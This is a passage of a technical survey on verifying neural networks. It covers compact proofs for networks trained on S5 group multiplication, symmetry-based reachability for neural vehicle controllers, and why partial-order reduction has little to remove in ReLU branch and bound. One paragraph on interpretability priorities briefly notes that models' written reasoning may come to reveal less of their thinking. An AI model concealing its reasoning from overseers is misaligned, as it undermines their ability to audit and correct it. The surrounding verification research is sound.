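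Failing to prove a bound doesn't show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. The coset pattern is real, and it follows from the ρ-set explanation. A neuron's left input list depends only on where the permutation x⁻¹ moves one point, so it takes the same value on whole cosets.

### From the explanation to a proof

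The ρ-set verifier compares the trained network with an idealised one that follows the explanation exactly:

1. Before verification, an automated search labels each neuron with a family of matrices ρ, two points b and b′, the vector a and a scale factor.
2. The verifier checks that the labels describe proper ρ-set circuits. The matrices must permute the points, and a and the scale must be constant within each circuit.
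3. It builds the idealised network from the labels. This network is exactly bi-equivariant.
4. It runs the idealised network on a single input and records the margin M between the correct answer and the best wrong one. By symmetry, M is the same for all 14,400 inputs.
5. For every input (x, y), it computes a limit L(x, y) on how much the differences between the two networks could reduce the margin.
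6. It returns the share of inputs for which M is greater than L(x, y).

The trained network is guaranteed to give the correct answer at each input counted in the last step. This is the margin argument for approximate symmetry, with a separate tolerance for each input instead of one worst-case ε. The labels can come from an unreliable search, because wrong labels can lower the proved accuracy but never raise it above the true accuracy.

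The fifth step is fast because the verifier doesn't compute the 120 scores for each input. The difference between the two networks' scores is a sum over the hidden neurons. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by the length of a vector of neuron outputs times the length of a vector of output weights. The verifier finds the length of the longest weight vector once for the whole network, so for each input it mainly has to compute the outputs of the 128 neurons.

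Running the trained network on every input takes time proportional to m|G|³, because there are |G|² inputs, |G| scores for each input and m neurons for each score. The verifier takes time proportional to m|G|².

### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ from different random starting weights. On inspection, 55 fitted the ρ-set explanation and 45 deviated from it in one of two recognisable ways.

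| | Run every input | ρ-set proof | Coset proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time grows as | m\|G\|³ | m\|G\|² | m\|G\|² |
| Average time | 2.20 s | 0.75 s | not stated |
| Average accuracy proved, all networks | 100% | 50.4% | 0% |
| Average accuracy proved, the 55 that fit | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |

The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. The 55 networks that fit the explanation had an average proven accuracy of 91.7 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the average across the 100 networks (0.55 × 91.7 ≈ 50.4). The average proven accuracy for the 45 that did not fit was therefore close to zero, even though those networks also answered nearly every input correctly.

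Results on other groups were weaker. Of 100 networks trained on the 24 permutations of four objects, 48 deviated from the explanation. For A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78 of 100 networks deviated, even though they had twice as many neurons as the S₅ networks. The verifier still proved useful bounds for some networks on both groups. Attempts to bound the cross-entropy loss, which also measures how confident a network is in its answers, gave no meaningful result even on S₅.

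### Why the proof was only three times as fast

The running-time formulas differ by a factor of |G| = 120, but the measured times differ by a factor of 2.9. Wu and colleagues do not explain the gap, though their procedure suggests several reasons.

Symmetry shortens only the check of the idealised network, which needs one run instead of 14,400. The trained network is not exactly symmetric, and its deviations vary from input to input, so the verifier still computes L(x, y) for every input.

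The formulas also leave out constant factors. Running every input takes about 221 million multiplications (128 × 120³) and as many additions. For each neuron and input, the verifier must evaluate both networks, subtract their outputs and add up squares. If this takes about ten operations, the total is around 18 million. By this rough count, the proof needs about 25 times less arithmetic, rather than 120 times less.

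The remaining gap is probably overhead. The verifiers ran on a laptop processor, which can do billions of operations a second, so 18 million should take far less than 0.75 seconds. Moving data through memory and starting many small calculations probably took most of that time.

The 0.75 seconds also exclude the search for the explanation, which Wu and colleagues ran several times for each network, keeping the labels that gave the best bound. Running every input takes 2.2 seconds and is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know the accuracy of one of these networks. The proof's speed advantage should grow for larger groups. With 720 elements instead of 120 and the same number of neurons, running every input would take 216 times as much arithmetic and the proof 36 times as much, though a larger group would probably need more neurons.

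If the network were exactly symmetric, a verifier could check the symmetry directly in its roughly 46,000 weights and then run it once, which would take on the order of a thousand times less arithmetic than running it on every input. Most of this potential saving is lost because the learned symmetry is only approximate. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the deviations that handles x and y separately and takes time proportional to m|G|, about as long as reading the weights. This bound avoids visiting every input but is looser.

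### Why the bounds were near 100 per cent or near 0

For most networks, the verifier proved either nearly perfect accuracy or nothing. This is partly because the idealised network has the same margin M at every input. The limits L(x, y) probably don't vary much either, because the trained network is nearly symmetric and the same weight errors affect every input. Almost all inputs therefore pass or fail together, depending on whether M is above or below the typical limit.

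Other networks failed because they did not have the structure that makes the idealised network symmetric. In some, the vector a differed between neurons of the same circuit, so replacing x by gx no longer just exchanges the neurons' roles, and the argument for bi-equivariance fails. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs (b, b′). Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as networks trained on modular addition approximate an integral.

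A bound of zero therefore reflects a gap in the explanation, not low accuracy. Wu and colleagues learned from the failed proofs that they did not understand some of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation on its accuracy and simplicity.

### Prospects for larger models

The S₅ proof depends on an argument written by hand for one task and one architecture. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a method that could in principle replace this manual work. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few features. The method bounds the difference between the model's activity in each layer and the crosscoder's reconstruction. This error builds up over the layers by the same rule as equivariance error. Each layer adds error partly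 because features interact inside a neuron, while the proof treats them one at a time.

On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the recipe gave useful bounds only within single layers of ordinary neurons, not for the whole model. The strongest feature at each neuron accounted for about 30 per cent of that neuron's total feature strength. An extra training penalty raised this share to 80 per cent but increased the reconstruction error by about 20 per cent. The penalty makes the crosscoder easier to reason about, but errors still accumulate from layer to layer.

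Researchers often explain a language model by training simpler networks to stand in for individual layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a neural network verifier to bound the largest difference between a layer and its stand-in over a set of inputs that covers rewordings of a sentence. The S₅ verifier bounds the same kind of distance.

For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the proved gap grew in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff thought it was probably too large there for meaningful interpretation. The largest differences they found by direct search grew too, so weakness in the verifier cannot be the only cause. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds in the training objective cut the proved gap by about 90 per cent. But verifiers cannot yet carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed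 a separate input set for each layer, and the guarantees for the layers do not combine into a proof about the model's output.

A better explanation of a language model might not reveal a useful symmetry. The S₅ networks learned one because group multiplication has a symmetry that connects all the inputs. Nobody knows of a comparable group of transformations that can turn any sentence into any other and change the correct response predictably. A compact proof about a language model would probably have to save work mainly by other means, as the proofs for networks that find the largest of four numbers do.

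Some leading research teams have given up complete explanations as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the previous year Anthropic's team moved away from trying to understand a model's mechanisms fully and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misaligned behaviour and the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking.

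One of the newer methods translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found these descriptions useful for auditing models, although the training process does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Such a description can help an auditor decide where to look, but it does not give a verifier an idealised network to run or a bound on the error.

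Others are more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

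If neurons are as easy to understand as Cammarata believes, labelling them may become much easier. Writing a compact proof would still require turning the labels into exact formulas and bounding how far the real weights deviate from them. In the S₅ experiment, every neuron in every network examined had the patterns that the two earlier research teams described, but the proofs succeeded for only about half of the networks.

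## Networks that steer symmetric physical systems

Unlike an image classifier, which runs once per image, a network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each output changes the state the network receives next. The vehicle and the network together therefore have states and transitions, much like the protocols that model checkers search. The states are lists of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, so a checker cannot store them one by one and has to work with sets of states.

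### Transforming a reachable set

Let x be the state of the vehicle and p its mode, for example the waypoint it is heading for. The vehicle moves according to dx/dt = f(x, p). The reachable set Reach(K, p) contains every state the vehicle can pass through within a given time if it starts in the set K. If this set contains no unsafe state, such as a position inside a building, the vehicle is safe for that time.

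Computing the exact reachable set of a nonlinear system is usually infeasible, so tools compute a somewhat larger set, typically a sequence of boxes, one for each short time interval. When the boxes are too loose, the tool cuts the start set into smaller pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Symmetry allows a tool to reuse this work. Let γ be an invertible transformation of the states and ρ a transformation of the modes. Suppose that for every x and p

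Dγ(x) · f(x, p) = f(γ(x), ρ(p)),

where Dγ(x) is the matrix of derivatives of γ. Then

Reach(γ(K), ρ(p)) = γ(Reach(K, p)).

*Using Symmetry Transformations in Equivariant Dynamical Systems for Their Safety Verification* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and Mitra, 2019) proved this for systems with one mode, and *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) extended it to several modes. The proof starts with a trajectory x(t) in mode p and its transformed version y(t) = γ(x(t)). By the chain rule, dy/dt = Dγ(x) · f(x, p) = f(y, ρ(p)), so y is a trajectory in mode ρ(p) that starts at γ(x(0)). Each starting state has only one trajectory, so the transformed trajectories are exactly the ones that start in γ(K).

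The over-approximations that tools compute transform in the same way. If a chain of boxes contains Reach(K, p), its image under γ contains every trajectory in mode ρ(p) that starts in γ(K). For a linear γ, computing this image takes about one matrix multiplication per box.

Unlike the quotient theorem for a single pass through a network, this theorem does not require a symmetric specification. It transfers the reachable set rather than the verdict, so the tool can then compare the transformed set with any obstacles near the new path.

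Sibai and Mitra (2020), in *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications*, give the example of a robot that follows waypoints. Its state is its position and heading θ. It drives at constant speed v in the direction θ, and turns at the rate (2v/L) · sin α, where L is its length and α is the angle between its heading and the direction of the waypoint. Shifting the robot and the waypoint by the same amount leaves α unchanged, and so does rotating them together, because rotation adds the same angle to the heading and to the direction of the waypoint. The reachable set for an eastbound leg of the route can therefore be shifted and rotated to give the reachable set for any other leg that the robot enters from the same relative positions.

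### The controller must be equivariant too

The robot steers by a formula. Suppose that a network h chooses the command instead, so that u = h(x, p) and dx/dt = g(x, u). Sibai, Li and Mitra (2020), in *SceneChecker*, show that the theorem still applies if some transformation β of the commands satisfies two conditions:

- Dγ(x) · g(x, u) = g(γ(x), β(u)), so the vehicle itself is symmetric;
- h(γ(x), ρ(p)) = β(h(x, p)), so the network is equivariant.

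The physical system often meets the first condition, at least approximately, but an ordinary trained network need not meet the second. If it doesn't, the vehicle may behave differently on eastbound and northbound legs, and a proof for one leg would not cover the other.

Relative coordinates guarantee the second condition for shifts. Suppose the vehicle is at (2, 1) and the waypoint at (5, 5), and the network receives only the difference, (3, 4). If both move by (100, −20), the difference is still (3, 4), so the network gives the same command whatever its weights are.

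Differences along fixed axes do not guarantee symmetry under rotation. A quarter-turn about the origin takes the vehicle to (−1, 2) and the waypoint to (−5, 5). This changes the difference from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which the network may handle differently. Measuring the difference in a frame that turns with the vehicle fixes this. If the vehicle originally faces east, the waypoint is 3 units ahead and 4 to the left. After the quarter-turn, the vehicle faces north and the waypoint is still 3 units ahead and 4 to the left.

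Sibai, Li and Mitra use a different frame, which turns with the current leg of the route. They took a quadrotor network that received differences along fixed axes and was not symmetric under rotation. Their patched controller first rotates the state so that the leg lies along a standard axis, then runs the network, and finally rotates the command back:

h′(x, p) = β_p⁻¹(h(γ_p(x), p₀)),

where p₀ is the rotated leg. This is canonicalisation, so the real quadrotor has to fly with the patch for the proof to apply. The jumps that canonicalising a point cloud can cause do not arise within a leg, because the frame stays fixed until the vehicle changes legs.

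If a network is only nearly equivariant, errors build up over control steps as they do over layers, and a control loop can run for far more steps than a network has layers. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies distances by at most 0.9, the error bound after 50 steps is about 0.1. If the factor is 1.1, the bound is 11.6. The error therefore stays small when the controller pulls nearby trajectories together, but the bound can become too loose to be useful when they drift apart.

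### Caching reachable sets and sharing them between vehicles

The first 2019 method adds a cache to DryVR, a tool that simulates one trajectory from the centre of a small start set and widens it by a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift from it. The cache is a tree in which each start set's children are the smaller sets the tool split it into. Before running a new simulation, the tool searches the tree for stored sets whose transformed copies cover the new start set, and tries to use those instead.

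Sibai and colleagues tested the cache on several linear and nonlinear systems and report speedups of more than 1,000 times in some cases. The largest gains came from symmetries that remove whole dimensions. For example, a car's position does not affect how it moves, so a tool can compute the reachable set from one position and shift it to all the others. If the tool would otherwise divide each of the car's five state variables into ten intervals, this reduces the number of combinations from 100,000 to 1,000. The paper's worked examples, which include cars and a model of fluid motion, have no neural controller.

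CacheReach, the tool from the second 2019 paper, uses one cache for all vehicles and all legs of their routes. It moves each leg into a common frame with the destination at the origin, looks up the transformed start set in the cache, and computes a new reachable set only if it finds no match. Because the vehicles fly independently, the tool analyzes them one at a time and then checks whether any two could be in the same place at the same time.

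Sibai and colleagues compared CacheReach with and without its cache on a linear system with three state variables and a fixed-wing aircraft with four. Neither had a neural controller. The table gives the times when DryVR computed the reachable sets.

| Vehicles | Linear system: no cache, cache | Aircraft: no cache, cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 min, 0.09 min | 3.7 min, 3.4 min |
| 2 | 0.36 min, 0.16 min | 10.8 min, 8.2 min |
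| 3 | 0.52 min, 0.19 min | 15.5 min, 10.6 min |

The paper reports savings of up to 66 per cent, though the largest in its results table is 64 per cent, for three linear vehicles. The savings depend on how often the routes repeat. The cache supplied 75 per cent of the reachable sets for the three linear vehicles, which followed shifted and rotated copies of one S-shaped path, but only 24 per cent for the three aircraft, which flew random crossing paths. For a single linear vehicle, looking up and transforming sets took more time than the cache saved.

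The shared frame can also reduce an infinite problem to a finite one. Suppose an aircraft flies an endless path of equal legs, each with a building at the same relative position, and always enters a leg from the same range of relative positions, speeds and headings. All the legs are then identical in the shared frame, so proving the aircraft safe on one leg proves it safe on all of them. Ip and Dill's data saturation similarly covers infinitely many data values with a finite search.

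### Merging the legs of a plan

Even with a cache, a tool goes through the plan leg by leg. Sibai and Mitra avoid this by merging legs before the search starts. They model the vehicle and its plan as a hybrid automaton, a system that moves continuously within a mode and jumps to another mode when its state enters a given region. They then combine modes related by a symmetry into one abstract mode.

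In one example, a robot drives around a rectangle with four waypoints. Shifting each waypoint to the origin merges all four modes into one, "drive to the origin". When the abstract robot arrives, its position jumps so that the next waypoint becomes the origin. The real plan has four such jumps, one for each corner, and the abstract robot may make any of them each time it arrives. It can therefore finish the first leg and continue as if it had finished the third, which the real robot never does.

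If the abstract robot is safe, so is the real one, but a collision of the abstract robot may be a false alarm. The quotient in model checking gives no false alarms because the symmetry preserves every transition of the system. For the robot, the symmetry preserves only the motion within each leg, and the obstacles and the order of the legs can be irregular.

Sibai and Mitra measured this trade-off for a robot on an S-shaped path made up of 16 legs. The last column shows how much symmetry enlarged each leg's start set on average.

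| Method | Symmetry | Sets computed | Time | Added volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg by leg | none | 18,591 | 1.30 min | – |
| Cache | shifts | 6,831 | 0.80 min | 0% |
| Cache | shifts and rotations | 2,421 | 0.32 min | 49% |
| Merged legs | shifts | 1,749 | 0.14 min | 23% |
| Merged legs | shifts and rotations | 1,513 | 0.14 min | 141% |

Adding rotations to the merged version saved no time and made the sets much looser. These runs compare how much computation each version takes. They do not prove safety, because they put fixed-size boxes around simulated trajectories without allowing for trajectories that drift apart. The robot steered using the formula given earlier, not a network.

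SceneChecker, which Sibai, Li and Mitra built on this theory, removes false alarms by refinement. It moves the obstacles beside each leg into the common frame, so the abstract vehicle has to avoid the obstacles of all the merged legs at once. If the vehicle might hit one, the tool splits a merged mode in two, assigns half of its legs to each new mode, and starts again. In the worst case it ends up with the original plan, so it can prove everything its reachability tool could prove without symmetry. The user must supply the symmetries, and SceneChecker does not check them.

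The main tests used a car and a quadrotor with conventional controllers, which correct the vehicle's course in proportion to its error and to how fast the error changes. For the car on a plan with 140 legs, SceneChecker took 0.66 minutes, CacheReach 37.4 and DryVR alone 11.3. The claim that SceneChecker is more than 30 times faster than CacheReach comes from this test. The comparison exaggerates SceneChecker's advantage, because CacheReach was slower here than DryVR alone, which uses no symmetry. SceneChecker was 17 times faster than DryVR alone on this plan and 21 times faster on one with 520 legs.

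The gain came from merging all 140 legs into one mode, so one reachable set, computed in 0.04 minutes, covered the whole plan. The rest of the 0.66 minutes went to other work, such as transforming legs and obstacles. Gravity limits the merging for the quadrotor, because rotating a climbing leg about the vertical axis cannot make it level. SceneChecker computed one reachable set for the quadrotor when the waypoints of the 140-leg plan were all at the same altitude, and 36 when they were at different altitudes.

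### The tests with neural controllers

Sibai and colleagues also ran SceneChecker on networks that steer the car and the quadrotor. The quadrotor's network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and chose among eight commands. It was trained to imitate a slower controller that plans ahead. The tests used the version with the rotation patch. The table compares SceneChecker, which used DryVR to compute its reachable sets, with DryVR alone.

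| Legs in plan | DryVR alone | SceneChecker, shifts | SceneChecker, shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 min | 1.9 min | 4.0 min |
| 458 | 46 min | 16.7 min | 14.0 min |
| 520 | 55 min | 5.3 min | 8.1 min |

The largest speedup was tenfold, on the longest plan with shifts alone. Shifts merged the plan's 520 legs into seven modes, which needed no refinement. Adding rotations merged all the legs into one mode, but this caused so many false alarms that the tool split the mode six times and again ended with seven. The rotation patch, which changed the controller, made verification slightly faster on one plan and slower on the other two.

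The neural controllers were less stable than the conventional ones, which made the reachable sets looser and required more refinement. For the car on the 520-leg plan, SceneChecker took 36.7 minutes with the neural controller and 4.5 minutes with the conventional one.

These results are also weaker than proofs about the network. DryVR treats the vehicle and its network as a black box and estimates from simulations how far trajectories can drift apart, so the result depends on that estimate. The researchers also tried two tools that analyse the network itself. NNV produced reachable sets too loose to use, and Verisig took up to 30 minutes for four legs. At that rate, 520 legs would take about 65 hours. For the longest plan with shifts, SceneChecker computed only 13 reachable sets. Verisig could compute that many in under two hours if each took as long as an ordinary leg. This rough estimate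 suggests that symmetry would help most with the slow tools that give proofs, though looser sets would probably cause more refinement.

### Building a controller with symmetry

Symmetry can also speed up the construction of a controller that is correct from the start. Sibai, Huriot and colleagues (2024) did this in *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* for a model ship that must dock without hitting obstacles. The standard method divides the ship's positions and headings into cells and allows a finite number of commands, here 729. It then works backwards from the cells at the dock, repeatedly adding cells from which some command leads safely into those already included.

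The method uses symmetry in two ways. First, shifts and rotations can move any position and heading to the origin, so the method needs only 729 reachable sets, one for each command, instead of the almost 20 million needed to cover every command in each of the 27,000 cells of the coarsest grid. Second, it groups cells from which the dock and nearby obstacles look similar to the ship. If a command works in one cell, the method tries it first in the rest of the group. A poor grouping wastes time but cannot make the controller unsafe, because the method still checks the command in every cell.

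The method describes the possible water currents by a box. Rotation does not map this box to itself, so the method has to allow for a larger box that contains all the rotated copies.

The full method was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the standard search. Only part of this gain came from the grouping. On the coarsest grid, grouping the cells and trying at most 400 commands in each cut the time from 2,496 to 2,315 seconds. The time fell to 1,479 seconds when the method also skipped cells too far from the newly solved ones to be solvable next. Skipping those cells without the guided order of commands saved no time. The method produces a lookup table with one command per cell, not a neural network.

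### Current tools for neural control loops

A yearly friendly competition compares tools that verify neural control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tools that took part in 2026, on 12 benchmarks. CORA represents reachable sets by polynomials, CROWN-Reach combines the bounding methods of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the vehicle's motion, and immrax and JuliaReach use other kinds of sets. The report does not mention symmetry in its descriptions of the four tools.

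Some of the benchmarks have symmetries. In the cruise-control benchmark, the network receives the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, but neither car's position. Shifting both cars equally along the road therefore changes nothing. In the specification, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 and the following car between 10 and 11. A tool could replace the two positions with the distance between the cars, which starts between 79 and 100, leaving five state variables instead of six.

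In another benchmark, a network steadies a cart on a spring by turning a weight inside the cart. Reversing the sign of every state variable and of the command is a symmetry of the cart, but an ordinary network does not necessarily reverse its command when the state variables change sign.

Reusing reachable sets would probably help as little on these two benchmarks as on a single robustness query, because each specification starts from one small box and has no repeated legs.

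## Partial-order reduction and whether networks have an equivalent

Symmetry reduction requires parts that are alike, but training gives every neuron its own weights. Partial-order reduction, the other standard remedy for state-space explosion, does not require this. It works because many steps of a concurrent system do not affect one another, so their order makes no difference.

### Independent steps and equivalent orderings

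Two steps are independent if neither enables or disables the other and both orders lead to the same state. If one process sets x to 2 and another sets y to 3, the result is the same whichever goes first. If both set x, the order matters, so the steps are dependent. Two reads of the same variable are independent, but a read and a write are not.

Two orderings are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent steps turns one into the other, and a checker needs only one ordering from each class of equivalent orderings. If one process writes a variable and two others read it, the three steps have six orderings, but swapping two adjacent reads changes nothing, so there are only four classes. With n readers there are 2ⁿ classes, because each reader can come before or after the write.

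Partial-order reduction saves the most when processes don't interact. If n processes each make a single step and share no data, they have n! orderings and 2ⁿ states, since each process either has or has not moved. All the orderings are equivalent, so it is enough to explore one, which passes through n + 1 states. For ten processes, that means 11 states instead of 1,024, and one ordering instead of 3,628,800. Symmetry reduction would also leave 11 states if the processes were interchangeable, one for each possible number of processes that have moved. Partial-order reduction leaves 11 states even if all ten processes run different programs.

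### Ample sets

A checker cannot list all the orderings and then discard the duplicates, because listing them is the work it is trying to avoid. It has to decide at each state which of the possible steps to follow. The steps it follows are called the ample set of that state, and it can safely ignore the others if four conditions hold:

- The ample set is empty only if no step is possible.
- On every path of the full system from this state, no step that depends on a member of the ample set occurs before some member of the set does.
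- If the ample set leaves out a possible step, all its members are invisible, meaning that they change none of the basic facts the property mentions.
- If a step is possible somewhere on a cycle of the reduced system, it belongs to the ample set of at least one state on that cycle.

The second condition justifies the reordering. If a path of the full system contains a step from the ample set, every step before the first such step is independent of it. We can therefore move that ample step to the front, one swap at a time, without changing the state the path leads to. If the path contains no such step, all its steps are independent of the ample set, and we can put a member of the set in front. In both cases, the checker follows the new path in place of the original.

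Invisibility matters because equivalent orderings can pass through different states. Suppose one process changes x from 0 to 1, another does the same to y, and the specification is that x is never 1 while y is 0. Both orders end in the same state, but only changing x first violates the specification. Both steps are visible, so the checker must follow both orders.

Without the condition on cycles, if one process repeats a harmless step forever, a checker could keep choosing that step and never reach a faulty step in another process.

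Under these conditions, the reduced system gives the right verdict for every property in linear temporal logic, which describes single runs, as long as the property does not use the operator "in the next state". But the second condition refers to the full system, which the reduction is meant to avoid building. Tools therefore use stricter conditions that they can check from the program text. For example, they may follow a single process if its next step uses only its own variables.

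### Reducing orderings while the program runs

The program text often does not show whether two steps will conflict. If two processes write to array positions that they compute as they run, a tool that reads only the text has to assume that the positions may coincide. Flanagan and Godefroid's dynamic partial-order reduction, from 2005, looks for conflicts that actually occur. It usually works in checkers that store no states but run the program repeatedly and control which process moves next:

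1. Run the program once, in any order.
2. Find the races, which are pairs of dependent steps by different processes with nothing in between that forces their order.
3. For each race, go back to just before the earlier step and start a run in which the later step comes first.
4. Do the same for the new runs until there are no races left to reverse.

Some of these new runs may be equivalent to earlier ones. Checkers use sleep sets to avoid completing these duplicates. After exploring the runs that start with process p, the checker does not let p move again until another process has taken a step that depends on p's step. The checker can still start a duplicate, but it abandons the run when there is no process left that it is allowed to move.

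Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues removed this waste in *Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2014). At each state, their algorithm explores a set of first steps, called a source set, that is often smaller than the set earlier algorithms needed. For each race, it also stores the whole sequence of steps needed to reverse the race, not just the first step. They prove that the algorithm explores exactly one run from each class and never abandons a run.

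They tested it on programs in Erlang, a language whose processes communicate mainly by messages. With one writer and 13 readers, the older dynamic method started 797,162 runs, abandoned most of them, and took 86 minutes. The optimal algorithm explored 8,192 (2¹³) runs in 86 seconds. The gains on real programs were smaller. The table also includes a simpler version that uses source sets but does not store whole sequences.

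| Program | Older method | Source sets only | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code analyser | 12,436 runs, 886 s | 3,600 runs, 317 s | 3,600 runs, 346 s |
| Process dictionary | 14,080 runs, 183 s | 8,328 runs, 105 s | 8,104 runs, 117 s |
| Worker pool | 6,018 runs, 182 s | 3,120 runs, 88 s | 2,680 runs, 80 s |
| Puzzle solver | 793,375 runs, 145 min | 536,118 runs, 102 min | 528,984 runs, 106 min |

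All three columns use partial-order reduction, so they do not show how much it saves compared with searching every ordering. On three of the four programs, the optimal algorithm took 4 to 11 per cent longer than the simpler version, because guaranteeing the minimum number of runs requires extra computation.

The extra computation can outweigh the saving. *A Pragmatic Approach to Stateful Partial Order Reduction*, by Cirisci, Enea and colleagues, studied checkers that do store states, using tests of shared data structures in Java. The simplest method follows a single thread whenever that thread's next step touches no shared object, and otherwise follows all threads. This was the best compromise when few orderings were equivalent. When many were, the fastest method added an approximate calculation of source sets. Both of the paper's methods based on source sets outperformed a version of the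 optimal algorithm adapted to stored states.

*Partial-Order Reduction Is Hard* (Herbreteau, Larroze-Jardiné and Walukiewicz, 2025) deals with checkers that store states. It proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of its input and output can always build a reduced system whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest possible.

One of their examples has n independent processes. Each takes two steps along one of two branches and ends in the same final state either way. Different choices give different runs, so 2ⁿ classes remain however well the checker handles the orderings. But the number of stored states depends on the ordering. If the checker finishes each process before starting the next, the two branches meet again each time and it stores 3n + 1 states. If it lets every process choose a branch first, it stores more than 2ⁿ. With ten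 processes, the checker stores 31 states in the first case and over a thousand in the second.

The 2014 algorithm's stored sequences could take up exponential memory. Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2024), in *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction*, removed this problem by starting each reversed run immediately instead of storing it for later, reversing each race only once, and describing the sleep sets compactly. On one benchmark with 20 threads and about 2.4 million runs, memory use fell from 22 gigabytes to 90 megabytes and time fell from 73 to 33 minutes. They also checked a Linux kernel mechanism that lets threads read shared data while others update it, which took about five minutes and just over 42,000 runs.

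### Why ReLU splits have no orderings to remove

A network's forward pass has no redundant orderings for partial-order reduction to remove. The layers run in a fixed order. The neurons within a layer do not affect one another, so a computer may evaluate them in any order, but a verifier treats the network as a function and never lists those orders. Rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order of additions, so a proof about the executed network has to bound the rounding error instead of choosing one order.

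The verifier's own search looks more promising, because it can split on the undecided ReLUs in any order. But it has no repeated orderings either:

1. Each split adds a constraint on the input. "A is active and B is inactive" describes the same inputs whichever constraint came first, so splits commute, as independent steps do.
2. Without reduction, a model checker follows every possible step from a state and so meets the same state along many orderings. Branch and bound chooses one undecided ReLU in each case and splits only on that one.
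3. The two new cases disagree about the phase of this ReLU, and so do all the cases that later splits produce from them. Any two finished cases therefore differ in the phase of at least one ReLU.
4. The verifier thus never reaches the same case twice, and partial-order reduction has nothing to remove.

With ten undecided ReLUs, a search that tried every order of splits would follow up to 10! · 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, paths. Branch and bound chooses one ReLU to split at each step, so it follows at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This choice works like choosing an ample set. Every full combination of phases includes a phase for the chosen ReLU, so we can reorder the splits to put that ReLU first.

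The remaining 1,024 cases come from choices between two phases, not from orderings. Partial-order reduction does not remove choices from protocols either, as the 2ⁿ classes in Herbreteau and colleagues' example show. Their checker avoids storing 2ⁿ states because the two branches of a process reach a common state, whereas the two cases of a ReLU split cover different inputs and never do.

The bounds a verifier computes may still depend on the order of splits, because many verifiers start from the bounds of the previous case. This affects how soon the verifier finishes a case, but does not create duplicate cases.

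Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply partial-order reduction to these splits, or an argument against doing so. Verifiers do repeat work, but not because they try the same splits in different orders. If splitting on A hardly improves the bounds, the verifier may need to split on B and C both where A is active and where it is inactive. The two searches then look almost the same, but they cover different inputs, so neither is a reordering of the other. To avoid the repetition, the verifier has to detect that it did not need to split on A.

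### Checking independent parts separately

In one situation, the verifier can determine this from the network's structure. Suppose the output is g(x) + h(y), where g and h are networks with no shared neurons, x and y are separate groups of inputs, and the allowed values of x do not depend on y. The largest output is then the largest value of g plus the largest value of h. If g has m undecided ReLUs and h has n, the verifier needs at most 2ᵐ + 2ⁿ cases instead of 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ. With ten in each part, that is 2,048 instead of 1,048,576. The verifier finishes one part before starting the other, as the checker does with processes.

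If the parts share an input, the separate bounds remain valid but may be too loose. For example, the two ReLUs that compute the distance between two numbers are never active together, so adding their separate upper bounds can overestimate the maximum distance.

In a fully connected network, every neuron reads every output of the previous layer, so there are no separate parts. Splitting can create them, because an inactive ReLU outputs 0 and no longer connects the layers on either side of it. But in a layer of 50 neurons, nearly all would have to be inactive before the network divided into separate parts. The method is more likely to help with networks designed with some separate components.

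### When one ReLU's phase fixes another's

Even in a dense network, many combinations of phases cannot occur. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) look for pairs of undecided ReLUs in which one phase of the first forces the second into a particular phase.

In their example, a second-layer ReLU receives the output of ReLU A minus the output of ReLU B. A's output lies between 0 and 2 and B's between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2 and the second-layer ReLU's phase is undecided. If B is inactive, its output is 0 and the difference lies between 0 and 2. The second-layer ReLU is then active, and the verifier does not need to split on it.

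Each such dependency rules out one of the four combinations of two phases, and so a quarter of all combinations in the network. Ten dependencies between separate pairs therefore leave (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, of the combinations. Dependencies that form a chain leave far fewer. Suppose ten ReLUs compute ReLU(x − 0.1), ReLU(x − 0.2) and so on up to ReLU(x − 1). Whenever one is active, so are all those with lower thresholds, so only 11 of the 1,024 combinations can occur.

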